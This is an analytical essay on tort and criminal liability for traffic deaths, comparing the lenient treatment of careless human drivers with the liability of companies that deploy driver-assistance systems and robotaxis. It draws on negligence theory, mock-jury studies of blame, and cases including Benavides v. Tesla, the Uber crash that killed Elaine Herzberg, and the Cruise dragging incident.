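The rules were shaped by a public dispute over cars, not just by their invention. In Brown Political Review's *Greg Shill on the Dominance of the Car*, Shill said that this dominance "was highly contested at the time" and referred to the historian Peter Norton. Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes American city streets before the 1920s as places where people walked, traded and played, and where the public tended to blame the motorist for a death. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed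 a petition to require devices that would limit cars to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. The industry and its allies then promoted the idea of jaywalking, which treated pedestrians as the ones who didn't belong in the street. Salon's *Why it's so hard to punish drivers who kill pedestrians* (2015) describes riots and vigilante attacks over crashes in the same early years. By the time most households owned a car, it was no longer common to blame the driver.

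Norton's history explains how the leniency could have begun, and psychologists point to habit to explain why it has persisted. Walker, Tapp and Davis's *Motonormativity* (2023) reports a survey in which 2,157 British adults saw either statements about driving or the same statements with a few words changed so that they concerned something else. In the survey, 75% agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes, but 17% agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes. The researchers call this double standard motonormativity. They think people absorb it over a lifetime, starting by watching their parents drive, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Essential Evidence 4 Scotland No 89 Motonormativity* (2024).

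In Streetsblog's *Where Does Motonormativity Come From and Which Country Has It Worst* (2025), Walker argues that, all else being equal, people should apply the same standard to the statements about smoking and driving. But driving gets people to work and smoking doesn't, so someone could accept car fumes and reject smoke without being biased. The gap in responses is large enough that bias probably explains some of it. Still, a question about fumes is only indirect evidence of how people judge a driver who has killed someone.

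Public leniency toward dangerous driving can change. Americans were once somewhat tolerant of drunk driving, and Kazis credits groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving with making it shameful. Drinking before driving was always a choice, so culpability alone cannot explain the change.

### Strict about lapses, lenient about paying

All these explanations assume that the law lets careless drivers off too easily. The best reply is that civil law is already stricter about carelessness than it appears, as Grady argued in *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988). He distinguished durable precautions, such as fitting good brakes, which anyone can take once and which then last, from nondurable ones, such as checking a blind spot, which drivers have to repeat and nobody remembers every time.

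Suppose a check takes a driver one second, worth about half a cent, and skipping it adds a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, skipping the check has an expected loss of ten cents, so it is negligent under the Hand formula. A driver who should make 50,000 checks a year and remembers 99.9% of them is very careful, but she is still negligent 50 times a year. Nobody can remember every check, however hard they try. Yet if one of those 50 lapses leads to a crash, a court asks only whether she checked that time.

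The legal standard of the reasonable person makes no allowance for the lapses of attention that real reasonable people have. Cooter and Porat therefore argue in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* that a lapse is not necessarily negligent, and that making people pay for reasonable lapses distorts the incentives of doctors, drivers and manufacturers to take care. For lapses, the negligence rule works much like strict liability. American juries sometimes forgive a lapse, but drivers cannot count on that, and insurers deciding whether to settle must allow for a jury that won't.

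If this is right, the law is lenient in how it treats drivers who fall short of the standard of care, not in the standard itself. Some of that leniency is deserved. Prison would be a strange response to the fifty-first slip of a driver who had remembered 49,949 times, and it would probably do little to improve her memory. Leniency about compensation is not deserved, because a family's loss is no smaller when the driver's fault is slight. Insurance spreads the cost over all drivers, so families could be compensated for more of their loss without ruining or condemning anyone.

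The defence also does not cover every inattentive driver. Looking at a phone, speeding, and driving on after nearly falling asleep are all choices. The driver in *Boutin* may have suffered a true lapse, but the Brooklyn driver picked up her phone. To tell such drivers apart, someone has to get the phone records and work out how long the driver was looking away, and police who have already classed a death as an accident have little reason to do so.

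## Do the reasons for leniency apply to a company that deploys AI?

A motorist who carelessly kills someone gets lenient treatment partly because she meant no harm, the people judging her drive too, and she has little money to take. Some lawyers add that road users all endanger each other and that the public has grown used to cars. Few of these reasons apply to a company that runs driverless taxis. Some don't apply to any company, even one with human drivers, and courts have long experience with such companies.

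### When the driver works for a company

An employer usually cannot claim to be too poor to pay damages. If a delivery driver kills a pedestrian, the family can sue the delivery company, which has revenue, assets and a larger insurance policy. The Connecticut lawyers whom Baker interviewed would not take a careless driver's house because that would ruin a second family. That objection has little force against a company. Lawmakers also expect companies to carry more insurance, and not only in trucking. California requires a company that puts driverless cars on public roads to show that it can pay $5 million, about 170 times what the state requires of an ordinary driver.

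Juries sometimes award far more than such sums. In December 2014 Trey Salinas was driving a pickup on an icy Texas interstate during a winter storm warning, with Jennifer Blake and her three children as passengers. He lost control, and the pickup "hurtled across a 42-foot-wide median", according to the state Supreme Court, quoted in Overdrive's *Texas Supreme Court overturns nuclear verdict against Werner* (2025). It hit an oncoming truck before the trucker had time to react. The crash killed one passenger and severely injured three other people.

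The family sued Werner Enterprises, which owned the truck, arguing that its trainee driver was going too fast for the ice. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Werner and its other staff, 14% on the trainee and 16% on Salinas. It awarded $92 million, which grew with interest to $116 million (Casady, *SCOTX Wipes Out $116M Judgment Against Werner in Fatal Crash Case*, 2025).

The Texas Supreme Court threw out the judgment in June 2025. The pickup would not have hit the truck if the truck had not been there, but the court held that this was not enough to make the defendant liable. Chief Justice Blacklock wrote that a defendant must have played a substantial role in causing the injury, enough to be "actually responsible for the ultimate harm" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds That Plaintiffs Must Prove Defendant's Negligence*, 2025). According to Cozen O'Connor's *Texas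 Supreme Court Narrows Employer Liability and Explains Standard for Proximate Cause* (2025), the ruling also defeats claims about the employer's own conduct when the employee's driving was not a proximate cause of the injury.

*Werner* would help a robotaxi company whose car was in the path of somebody else's crash. Allred and Azam (2026), in *The Road Ends at Proximate Cause*, read it as a limit on liability for accidents that outside forces set in motion. It would not help a company whose own vehicle ran somebody over. In Georgia, the trucking company Schneider is fighting a $47 million verdict over a 2017 death. Schneider argues that it could not cross-examine a former defendant who became a key witness, according to Law360's *Schneider Fights $47M Verdict In Ga. Crash Death Appeal*.

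Verdicts of this size are a poor guide to ordinary claims. Most claims settle, huge verdicts make the news because of their size, and higher courts sometimes reverse them. Injuries that need lifelong care can also cost more than deaths. The split of responsibility in *Werner* is better evidence about leniency than the total. The jury blamed the company five times as much as its driver, because jurors could examine how the company had trained, supervised and scheduled him. A private motorist makes no such decisions.

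Whether a company can pay also depends on how its owners have structured it. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi had run down a pedestrian in New York, and the fleet's owner had divided it among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The state's highest court held that thin funding alone did not make the owner personally liable. The owners of a robotaxi start-up could try the same arrangement, and only a requirement like California's $5 million would stop them from leaving victims with almost nothing.

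Criminal law remains lenient toward companies, which cannot go to prison. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire, and was fined about $3.5 million, the legal maximum. It also agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with the victims of that fire and several other fires. If companies that deploy AI get less leniency than drivers, it will probably be because they have to pay more, not because prosecutors convict them.

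### A motorist or a taxi fleet?

For liability, a robotaxi company is more comparable to a taxi company than to the average human driver, the usual benchmark in discussions of robotaxi safety. A taxi company also carries strangers for money, and it is liable for the negligence of the drivers it employs. Walker Smith's *Automated Driving & Product Liability* raised the possibility of offering automated driving as a service instead of a product, as Waymo does. Waymo's customers don't own the cars, so a victim doesn't have to go through a motorist's small insurance policy to reach the company. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, from the opinion newsletter Changing Lanes, reports that Waymo accepts liability for the operation of its driving system.

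Taxi companies have often avoided vicarious liability by treating their drivers as independent contractors, so the human industry was not always as strict a model as it sounds. But a company whose software does the driving has no driver to reclassify. Some states also require companies that carry passengers to take more than ordinary care of them, though this duty does not extend to pedestrians. California requires "the utmost care", while New York abandoned its version of the rule in 1998.

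The shared-risk argument is weaker for a taxi fleet than for a motorist. A motorist can say that she walks too, and that other people's cars endanger her. A company faces no such physical danger. Its employees and shareholders do, but they are seldom the ones who would pay compensation, and an empty robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no occupant at risk. On Fletcher's principle, the company owes compensation to a pedestrian its car injures, whether or not the company was careless. Slavny's test of who could have avoided the risk and who benefits would also usually point to the company, which designs or chooses the driving system and collects the fare. The shared-risk argument keeps some force when a robotaxi with a passenger collides with another car, because each vehicle endangers the people in the other.

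Habit has given robotaxi companies little protection so far. People who grew up watching their parents drive hardly notice the dangers of driving, but they notice a car with no driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, named overreaction to accidents as one of three psychological obstacles to the technology. This could change, as it did for ordinary cars. Americans blamed motorists in the 1920s but had largely stopped by the time most households owned a car. If driverless taxis become as common, people may come to see their crashes as ordinary too. Legislators who want the technology could also protect it from lawsuits, as they have protected motoring, whatever jurors think.

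### One error in every car

The moral argument for leniency is that a lapse of attention shows little wickedness and nobody can remember every check, but software makes a different kind of mistake. The very careful driver from the earlier example should make 50,000 checks a year and forgets 50 of them. Her lapses have an expected cost of ten cents each, or $5 a year in total, and no amount of effort would remove them all.

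Now suppose that a company runs 3,000 taxis. Each makes 500,000 such checks a year because it is on the road all day, and a software flaw makes it miss one check in a thousand, the same rate as the driver. The fleet misses 1.5 million checks a year, at an expected cost of $150,000. If an engineer could remove the flaw for $50,000, the repair would pay for itself in four months, and leaving the flaw in place would be negligent under the Hand formula. Checking a blind spot, a nondurable precaution in Grady's terms, becomes a durable one for the company.

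Luck also affects a fleet's record less than a single driver's. Most careless drivers never kill anybody, so we learn little from a death about how one driver compares with the rest. American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet that covered 500 million miles would be involved in crashes that killed about six people. If the actual number were two or twelve, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A court or regulator can therefore judge the fleet by the risk it creates, which nobody can do for the Brooklyn driver with her phone.

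Companies also make many of their choices in advance, with time to think. An Uber test car with a human operator killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors had reportedly detected her six seconds earlier, but according to Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Uber had disabled the automatic braking system. The operator was watching television on her phone. Her inattention resembles an ordinary driver's, but Uber had decided about the braking system in advance.

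The car recorded what its sensors detected. Such records solve a problem that arises in ordinary crashes, where police seldom establish how long a driver was looking away. But the company holds the records. Changing Lanes complains that Tesla, unlike other operators, redacted the narratives of all fifteen crashes in its robotaxi reports as confidential business information.

Engineers also err in good faith, and a programmer who mistypes a line late at night has made as innocent a mistake as a driver who forgets to check a blind spot. Much modern driving software also learns its behaviour from examples, so it may make mistakes that nobody chose or wrote down. Some repairs create new dangers. For example, a car that brakes for every doubtful shadow will be hit from behind more often. No test programme finds every rare situation, and a company that waited for a perfect design would never deploy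 anything.

These are good reasons not to treat each crash as proof of a bad design or to condemn individual engineers, but they are much weaker reasons for paying victims less. A company can hire reviewers to catch its programmers' slips, while a driver alone in her car has no one to catch hers. Her lapses are also unplanned, however many she has had, whereas a company learns from its crashes. Once it knows that its cars misjudge, say, people pushing bicycles, and it leaves the cars on the road unchanged, the next death of that kind looks more like recklessness than inattention.

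### Whom people blame

Jurors may forgive a driver because they remember near misses of their own, but they share no such experience with software. Psychologists have tested whether people judge machines more harshly than human drivers, mostly by describing a crash to volunteers and asking who was to blame.

The test closest to a courtroom used 967 judges from the United States and Canada, nearly all of them trial judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, told them about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. In both versions, the taxi company had self-driving and human-driven cars with similar accident rates, and all the other facts were the same.

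In their first experiment, with 518 usable answers, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, judges put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove. The judges came from Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, where a victim who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. At those averages, a pedestrian with a $10,000 loss would collect $5,200 if the taxi drove itself and nothing if a person drove. Two thirds of the judges would have let her recover something when the taxi drove itself, compared with about half when a person drove.

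In a second experiment, other judges set damages for pain and suffering after a similar crash in a crosswalk. The average award was $330,000 for the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the human-driven one, but the median was $100,000 for both. Some of the difference in averages arose because 13% of judges awarded nothing in the human-driven version, compared with 6% in the self-driving version.

The defendant was the same taxi company in both versions, so hostility to corporations cannot explain the gap in fault. The gap is also modest. Judges gave a human driver called Brad 39% of the fault on average, while other judges gave one called Bonnie 47%. That eight-point difference could be chance, but it is nearly as large as the gap between the human driver and the machine.

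Other experiments on fully automated cars mostly agree. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found in two studies that people made allowances for both human and automated drivers in hard situations, but still blamed the automated car more. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports the same pattern in five of six simulated crashes. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, volunteers judged cases in which the driver had to choose who would be hurt, and tended to find a human driver's choice more acceptable than a machine's. The researchers suggest, as one possible reason, that volunteers could imagine themselves making a split-second decision at the wheel, which is the fellow-feeling explanation.

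Hidalgo and colleagues gave volunteers dozens of scenarios with either a person or a machine as the actor. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), they proposed the more general rule that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This tendency favors a careless driver who causes a terrible crash without meaning any harm over a driverless car that causes the same crash.

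One survey conflicts with this. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that 56% of 420 participants did not hold an automated car responsible for a crash, while 42% did not hold a human driver responsible. The conflict may arise because the question was about the car, not its maker. Someone who thinks a car cannot be responsible for anything would not hold it responsible, but may still expect its maker to pay.

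People react differently when a human and a machine share the driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, one human and one machine. When only one of them erred, people blamed that one, with no reliable difference between human and machine. When both erred, with the main driver staying on course toward a pedestrian and the backup failing to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies.

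People blamed the car and its maker less when there was also a human to blame. Blame for the car and its maker averaged 76 when the car that killed the pedestrian was fully automated, 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising, and 49 when the human was driving and the machine was the backup. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* similarly found that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that automation had made it harder for the driver to take over. A company that removes the human from the car therefore also removes the person who would have taken much of the blame.

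Some results on shared driving conflict with this. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study, also of semi-automated cars, whose participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, that study compared crashes that the automation caused with crashes that the human caused, whereas Awad and colleagues found a gap in cases where both had failed. This difference explains part of the disagreement, but not why Awad and colleagues found no reliable gap when only one driver was at fault.

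People may also blame automated cars for crashes that others cause. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with about 5,000 participants in which another vehicle was at fault. Participants held the makers of an innocent automated car more liable than the driver or maker of an innocent ordinary car. The researchers attribute this to automated cars standing out, which leads people to imagine what the car might have done to avoid the crash. The *Werner* jury did something similar with a human trucker and his employer, and judges can prevent this by applying the Texas Supreme Court's rule about substantial causes.

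These judgments reflect a demand that machines be much safer than people. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people what levels of risk they would accept from self-driving cars and from human drivers. People tolerated self-driving cars only at a quarter to a fifth of the risk they tolerated from human drivers. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced much of this demand to drivers' belief that they are better than average. Someone who thinks she drives better than most people would expect to gain little from a car that matches the average driver. The same belief could make a juror think that she would have stopped in time.

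### From a survey to a verdict

None of the volunteers heard witnesses or lawyers, or deliberated with other jurors. The gap also shrank in more realistic tests. Awad and colleagues found a 17-point gap when paid online workers read short descriptions of the crash. It fell to 11 points when the crash was presented as a realistic newspaper article, and to 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. The direction held in most groups of respondents, but a 2.6-point gap is too small for a lawyer to plan a trial around. The researchers concluded that juries would put too little pressure on carmakers when a human was also at fault. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did assign the driver two thirds of the fault, but it also ordered Tesla to pay more than $200 million.

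Legal rules also redirect blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American mock jurors divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping scam and a loss of data. The choices included the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and 36% gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. Some of the AI's share often went to the user or the victim rather than the deployer, in between 27% and 73% of cases depending on how one counts.

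Such a shift can cost the victim money. If a juror gave the AI 20% of the fault for a $100,000 loss and then moved that 20% to the victim, the victim would collect $20,000 less. This could happen with cars as well as chatbots. In *Not in Control, but Liable*, Zhai found that people in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars and taxis more responsible for a crash than the passengers of an ordinary taxi, although neither group had been driving. Participants expected the occupants to have foreseen the possible consequences of using a driverless car.

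Jurors who know how their fault percentages affect compensation may also adjust them. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Best and Donohue showing that real juries were less likely to put most of the fault on the victim in states where that would leave the victim with nothing. This comparison between states cannot prove that the rule influenced jurors, and few participants in Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment moved a percentage across such a cutoff after learning the rule. An experiment on 6,200 South Koreans, completed in March 2026, should help separate survey opinion from legal judgment. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025) describes its design, in which some participants judge crashes as mock judges, in legal language, and others judge the same crashes in everyday words.

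Lawyers settle cases by guessing what a jury would do, so predictions about juries matter even in cases that never reach one. Marchant and Bazzi describe a motorcyclist who sued General Motors after a collision with one of its self-driving cars in San Francisco. The police report blamed only him, but GM settled. If companies believe that jurors dislike automated cars, victims may collect more whether or not the belief is true.

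### Companies that weigh lives against costs

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist, tested defence lawyers' long-standing complaint that jurors are harsher on companies because companies can afford to pay. In a 1996 paper, he gave mock jurors the same injury with a poor man, a rich man or a corporation as defendant. They treated the corporation more harshly, but the rich man no more harshly than the poor one, so wealth alone could not be the reason. An earlier mock-jury experiment by Hans and Ermann, which Rachlinski and Wistrich cite, also found people readier to hold a corporation liable than an individual who had done the same thing.

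Hans's later research on jurors, which Nguyen and colleagues summarize, suggests that people expect more care from a corporation than from an individual. The same jurors were often suspicious of injured people who sued, which helps companies. If MacCoun and Hans are right, a small AI start-up should expect jurors to hold it to the same high standard as Alphabet, Waymo's parent, though it has far less money to pay damages.

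Jurors are especially hard on a company that has weighed safety against cost. The usual example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, was struck and caught fire. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Jurors learned that Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger and that repairs would have cost a few dollars a car. In 1978 they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. But in 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three other deaths.

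People remember the case for a memo in which Ford weighed a safety improvement costing $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in all, against 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles. Ford valued each death at $200,000 and the total benefit at $49.5 million, so the improvement looked wasteful. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the popular story was largely wrong. Ford had written the memo for federal regulators, about rollover fires across the whole industry, using the regulators' own value for a life, and the Grimshaw jury never saw it.

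The memo used the method of the Hand formula, and its conclusion depended on the dollar value it assigned to a life. At the Transportation Department's current figure of $13.7 million, 180 deaths come to about $2.5 billion, while the improvement would cost roughly $1 billion in today's money, so the same calculation would have favored making Ford's cars safer.

Jurors seem to object to a company weighing safety against cost at all, as well as to the value it puts on a life. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service cases about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. A careful analysis of risks and costs did not protect the company from punitive damages, and tended to make things worse. A company that had used a higher value for a life, and so had given safety more weight, could face a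 larger award. Viscusi attributed this to jurors starting from the higher figure when they chose a punishment.

Marchant and Bazzi list cost-benefit analysis, secrecy and exaggerated safety claims among the things likely to turn jurors against makers of automated cars. They expect larger and more frequent punitive awards than in earlier car lawsuits, although they think complying with safety standards will win a maker some sympathy. A developer of driving software can hardly avoid cost-benefit analysis. It has to decide how sure the system must be that an object is a person before the car brakes, knowing that a lower threshold means more needless stops and a higher one means more people hit. Motorists make the same trade-off whenever they choose a speed, but they leave no written record of it that a lawyer could show a jury.

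## What has happened so far when an automated car killed or injured someone?

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone while talking to an airline about a flight to a funeral. As he reached down for it, the car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped to look at the stars and were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he survived with broken bones and a brain injury.

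Florida treated McGee much as New York would have treated the Brooklyn driver. He pleaded no contest to careless driving, accepting the penalty without admitting guilt. According to the Miami Herald's *Family of woman slain in 2019 Florida Keys crash blames Tesla autopilot*, a judge fined him $1,000 plus $100 in court costs and withheld adjudication, sparing him a formal conviction. He also settled with the victims for an undisclosed amount.

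In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over the same crash.

### How the jury reached $243 million

Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out claims that the car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it (Fortune, 2025). The jury heard claims that the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate.

The plaintiffs said the design lacked geofencing that would have kept McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera that would have checked that he was watching where he was going, and better automatic braking that would have responded to hazards outside the car's lane. Their lead lawyer also attacked the name "Autopilot". WLRN's *Miami jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* quotes him as saying that other carmakers use terms like "driver assist" so that people don't rely on the system too much. McGee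 testified, "I trusted the technology too much," and said he had expected the car to warn him and brake.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Its manual told drivers to keep control of the car, he had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing, and he had his foot on the accelerator. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, according to the pre-trial ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, but McGee had pressed the pedal and reached 62. The two sides disagreed about which parts of Autopilot, including the automatic emergency brake, were still working after that.

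The jury put two thirds of the fault on McGee and a third on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and in Florida a defendant normally pays only its own share:

33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Insurance Journal reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's share was about $86 million, but the victims can't collect it because he settled before the trial and the verdict does not bind him. Unless his settlement was very large, their compensation will be far less than the losses the jury found. Some states let a victim collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, and Tesla might have owed most of the $129 million there.

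The other $200 million was punitive damages. Bloom had allowed the plaintiffs to seek them, writing before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life". Only Tesla faced punitive damages. The jury decided the whole case in seven hours, according to the Miami Herald's *Jurors blame Tesla for fatal Florida Keys crash, award victims $242 million*.

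Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer that would have avoided the verdict, according to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric cars that is often critical of the company. The judgment is still less than Tesla's average daily revenue in 2025.

The jury nearly did not see some of the data that the car recorded in the seconds before the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have this data, until an expert they hired recovered it. Tesla called its denial an honest mistake. The judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

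### Tesla's appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that Tesla should not be liable. They say the missing features were not customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. They add that ordinary buyers would not have expected a car to take control back from someone pressing the accelerator, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. In their view,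 the jury penalized Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and other carmakers will respond by adding none.

The argument about custom is weaker than it looks, because General Motors had sold a system with both a driver-facing camera and geofencing since 2017, although only on one Cadillac model. The features were rare, but Tesla could have used them. Tesla has a better argument about causation. Plenty of people reach for a phone in cars with no automation, and nobody can know whether McGee would have done so without Autopilot. But he testified that he was relying on it, and jurors were entitled to believe him.

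The plaintiffs' case for the verdict rests on what Tesla knew. Their lawyers wrote that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it "knew were not suitable for its use", and told the jury that the system should have shut off when McGee showed signs of distraction. They concede that McGee was negligent, but argue that a careful designer should have expected that kind of negligence.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group supporting Tesla, notes that the case was tried only on strict liability, while punitive damages require grievous fault. The jury made no specific findings about Tesla's state of mind. The group also relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. That court was deciding before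 trial whether a widow could add a punitive claim, so it did not have the evidence the Miami jury heard. The victim in *Banner* was driving the Tesla, whereas Benavides had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. But a federal court applying Florida law has to take a state appeals court's decision seriously.

Even if the judges allow some punitive damages, they may reduce the amount. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want a limit of three times Tesla's share of the compensation, and the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the Constitution allows no more than an amount equal to that share.

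| What the appeals court might do | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the award alone | $200 million | $243 million |
| Limit it to three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million |
| Limit it to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million |
| Strike it out | $0 | $43 million |

The outcome depends largely on which number the court multiplies. Three times the victims' full loss would be $387 million, and the award is well below that.

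Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems in future cases and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, but its sponsor, Senator Tom Leek, can file it again.

### Driver assistance is a special case

*Benavides* is the largest known award against a company over an automated car, but it is limited evidence about driverless cars. McGee was legally the driver, was supposed to be watching the road, and was overriding the system's speed limit. Two of the three alleged defects, the missing camera and the missing geofence, concern how a company manages a human who is supposed to supervise, and a robotaxi has no such human. Only the claim about braking would apply directly to a robotaxi.

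A robotaxi company facing the same jury might have owed the whole $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million, because there would have been no driver to share the blame. But it would not have sold a customer something called Autopilot while telling him he was in charge, and that mixed message was probably a major reason for the punitive damages.

Tesla has done better in other cases, especially when the person hurt was its own customer. Juries in California found for the company in two Autopilot trials in 2023. In one, the driver's car had swerved into a kerb on a city street. In the other, a Model 3 had left a highway and hit a tree, killing the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that he had been drinking and that *Benavides* was the first such trial with a victim outside the car. Three trials are too few to show that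 having a victim outside the car changed the result, but a bystander is a more sympathetic plaintiff than a driver who ignored the manual.

Use of the accelerator is also at issue in a Texas case. A Model 3 crashed into a family's house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old grandmother, which led to a lawsuit in 2026. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone, found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down and "overrode" Autopilot. This finding helps Tesla less than it might seem to, because federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits, although investigators' factual findings can be admitted, and because McGee had overridden part of Autopilot too.

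Prosecutors have charged the drivers. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez in their Honda. Riad was apparently the first American charged with a felony over a death involving a widely used driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation. He also had to pay about $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. Autopilot did not excuse Riad, and his sentence was not noticeably different from those of the careless drivers in CalMatters' records.

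### Test cars and the people paid to watch them

The same thing happened when the company owned the car and employed the person behind the wheel. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and in 2023 received three years' probation.

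Vasquez had been watching television, so the charge against her was not surprising, but the NTSB's findings about Uber make the decision to charge only her look worse. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road in the middle of a block. The system classified her by turns as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and each time the label changed it lost its estimate of where she was heading. When it finally detected an emergency, a deliberate one-second delay, meant to prevent false alarms, held back its response. Uber's engineers and managers had made these design choices, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, before Vasquez got into the car.

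No single Uber employee had obviously committed a crime, though. Criminal law focuses on a person who did something blameworthy at a particular moment, and Vasquez fitted that description better than a design process did. The civil side went faster, and Uber settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband within two weeks for an undisclosed amount.

Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state, and the company stopped its tests everywhere for about nine months. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

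In December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt with a backup driver started to change lanes in San Francisco, then moved back as Oscar Nilsson was riding past on his motorcycle. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued GM in *Nilsson v. General Motors*. His complaint alleged that the car itself had driven negligently, and did not mention a defect. In its formal answer, GM accepted that the car had to use reasonable care. GM paid Nilsson to settle the case in 2018, so no judge had to decide whether a car can be negligent.

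### Cruise

Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, is the fullest example of what can happen after a driverless car injures someone. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi braked but still hit her. It then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

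Cruise could have blamed the first impact on the driver who fled, much as Werner Enterprises blamed the pickup that crossed the median. The dragging would have been harder to excuse, because Cruise's software moved the car. Cruise settled, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, so no court ever divided the blame.

The penalties were for how Cruise reported the crash, which it had shown or described to regulators without making the dragging clear. California's Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, fined it $1.5 million over incomplete reports. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution. None of the roughly $2.1 million in fines was for running over a woman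 and dragging her, which puts Cruise in a similar position to many of the drivers in New York.

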